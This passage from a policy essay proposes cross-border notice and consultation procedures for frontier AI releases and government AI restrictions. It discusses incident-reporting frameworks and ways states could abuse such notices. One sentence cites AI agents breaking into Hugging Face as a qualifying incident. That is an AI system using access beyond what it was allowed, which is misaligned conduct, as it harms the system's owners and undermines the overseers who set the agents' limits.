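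A three-week procedure could work as follows. The developer tells its own government about the planned release and provides its test results. If the model crosses a danger threshold that states have agreed on in advance, the government notifies all those states the same day. The notice gives the release date, the kind of danger, and whether the model is more dangerous than those already available. National testing institutes receive the sensitive results in confidence.

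Other governments have two weeks to reply and can ask for specific changes, such as another month to repair hospital software. In the last week the deciding government answers in writing and makes its decision. It can reject every request but must explain why. Releases below the threshold need no consultation, which would spare most developers the delay.

Developers could reduce the cost of waiting by offering the model as a hosted service first. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the China-based World Internet Conference, suggests releasing open models in phases according to their capabilities and risk of misuse. During the hosted phase, customers could pay to use the model, foreign institutes could evaluate it, and the developer could still switch it off. If hosting halved the daily cost of waiting, the test would allow a wait of more than 47 days.

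Competition is a bigger obstacle than secrecy. A Chinese developer that waits three weeks may lose customers to an American one that publishes at once, and vice versa. The two governments would probably have to introduce the waiting period at the same time.

### What existing proposals would report

Most proposals for cross-border reporting cover accidents and misuse. The World Internet Conference report proposes common reporting forms, the sharing of near misses, contact points in different countries and response deadlines, but doesn't say how long those deadlines should be. It found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it studied had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

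The report defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm such as injury, property loss or disruption to critical infrastructure. OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face would qualify, but the June order would not, because a government caused the disruption by restricting two working models.

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) criticised countries that seek strategic advantage through export controls and called for a framework centred on the UN. Yet the mechanisms in the organisation's 2026 report include no duty to give notice of an export control.

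The OECD's 2025 common reporting framework, which the newer report draws on, is also about incidents. The reporting systems that speakers asked the Security Council for in September and the planned channel between Washington and Beijing are about incidents too.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, by O'Brien and colleagues (2024), comes closer to what an affected state needs before a release. It proposes that developers and researchers report a model's dangerous abilities to a coordinator, even if no harm has occurred, and that the coordinator warn the people able to prepare defences. The proposal is for the United States, but the coordinator could also warn Kenya's cybersecurity agency. Kenya would then know about the model's abilities but not how the US government plans to respond.

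The EU already requires some notice from foreign companies. Under its AI Act, a developer that wants to offer a general-purpose model in the EU must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the training passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. This also applies to models with open weights. The largest Chinese models would exceed the threshold if ChinaTalk's figure is right. But companies notify only the Commission, so Kenya gets no warning, and the rule doesn't cover government decisions.

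None of these arrangements would have given Japan advance notice of the June order or Thailand advance notice of the chip rule. The nuclear suppliers' exchange of refusals is a better precedent for those cases because its members report their own officials' decisions.

### Flooding, delay and empty notices

A state can hide an important notice among hundreds of trivial ones. Suppose it sends 200 a year, of which four matter, and a small ministry in another country has time to study 20. If the ministry picks those 20 at random, it has about a 65% chance of missing all four that matter.

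A loose threshold can cause the same problem even without bad intent. The Chinese proposal covers models that rank in the global top ten, and ChinaTalk warns that ranking high on a single narrow measure might be enough to qualify. Thirty rankings could produce up to 300 entries. An international system would need a few specific tests of danger, like the four questions in the health regulations. It could also limit each state to a small number of urgent notices a year unless the state gave reasons for sending more.

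Affected states can abuse consultation by asking for one study after another. The deadline should therefore apply automatically, and a state that does not reply should be treated as having no objection. Governments could allow one short extension if a state names the information it still needs and explains how that could change the decision.

The deciding state can also cause delay by waiting to start the notice period. The period should begin with an event that has a clear date, such as a developer's application or the signing of an order, rather than with the end of an internal assessment.

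A government can meet the deadline with a notice that contains nothing useful. When China tested an intercontinental missile over the Pacific in September 2024, Japan said it had received a warning about falling space debris but no notice of a missile. A fixed form makes vague notices harder to send because the government has to name the model, the users affected and the type of danger. If it leaves a field blank for security reasons, it should say so and fill it in once those reasons have passed.

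Governments also need protection against what happened to South Africa, which faced travel bans after it reported the Omicron variant in 2021. States could agree not to restrict another country's AI products merely because it reported a problem promptly, while remaining free to act on the danger itself.

Late notice of an open-weight release would be easy to prove, because anyone can compare the time of the notice with the time the weights appeared. Customers would also see if they suddenly lost access. A private request to a company, like the one that limited access to GPT-5.6, is much easier to conceal. Foreign governments could detect such requests more reliably if developers also had to report them.
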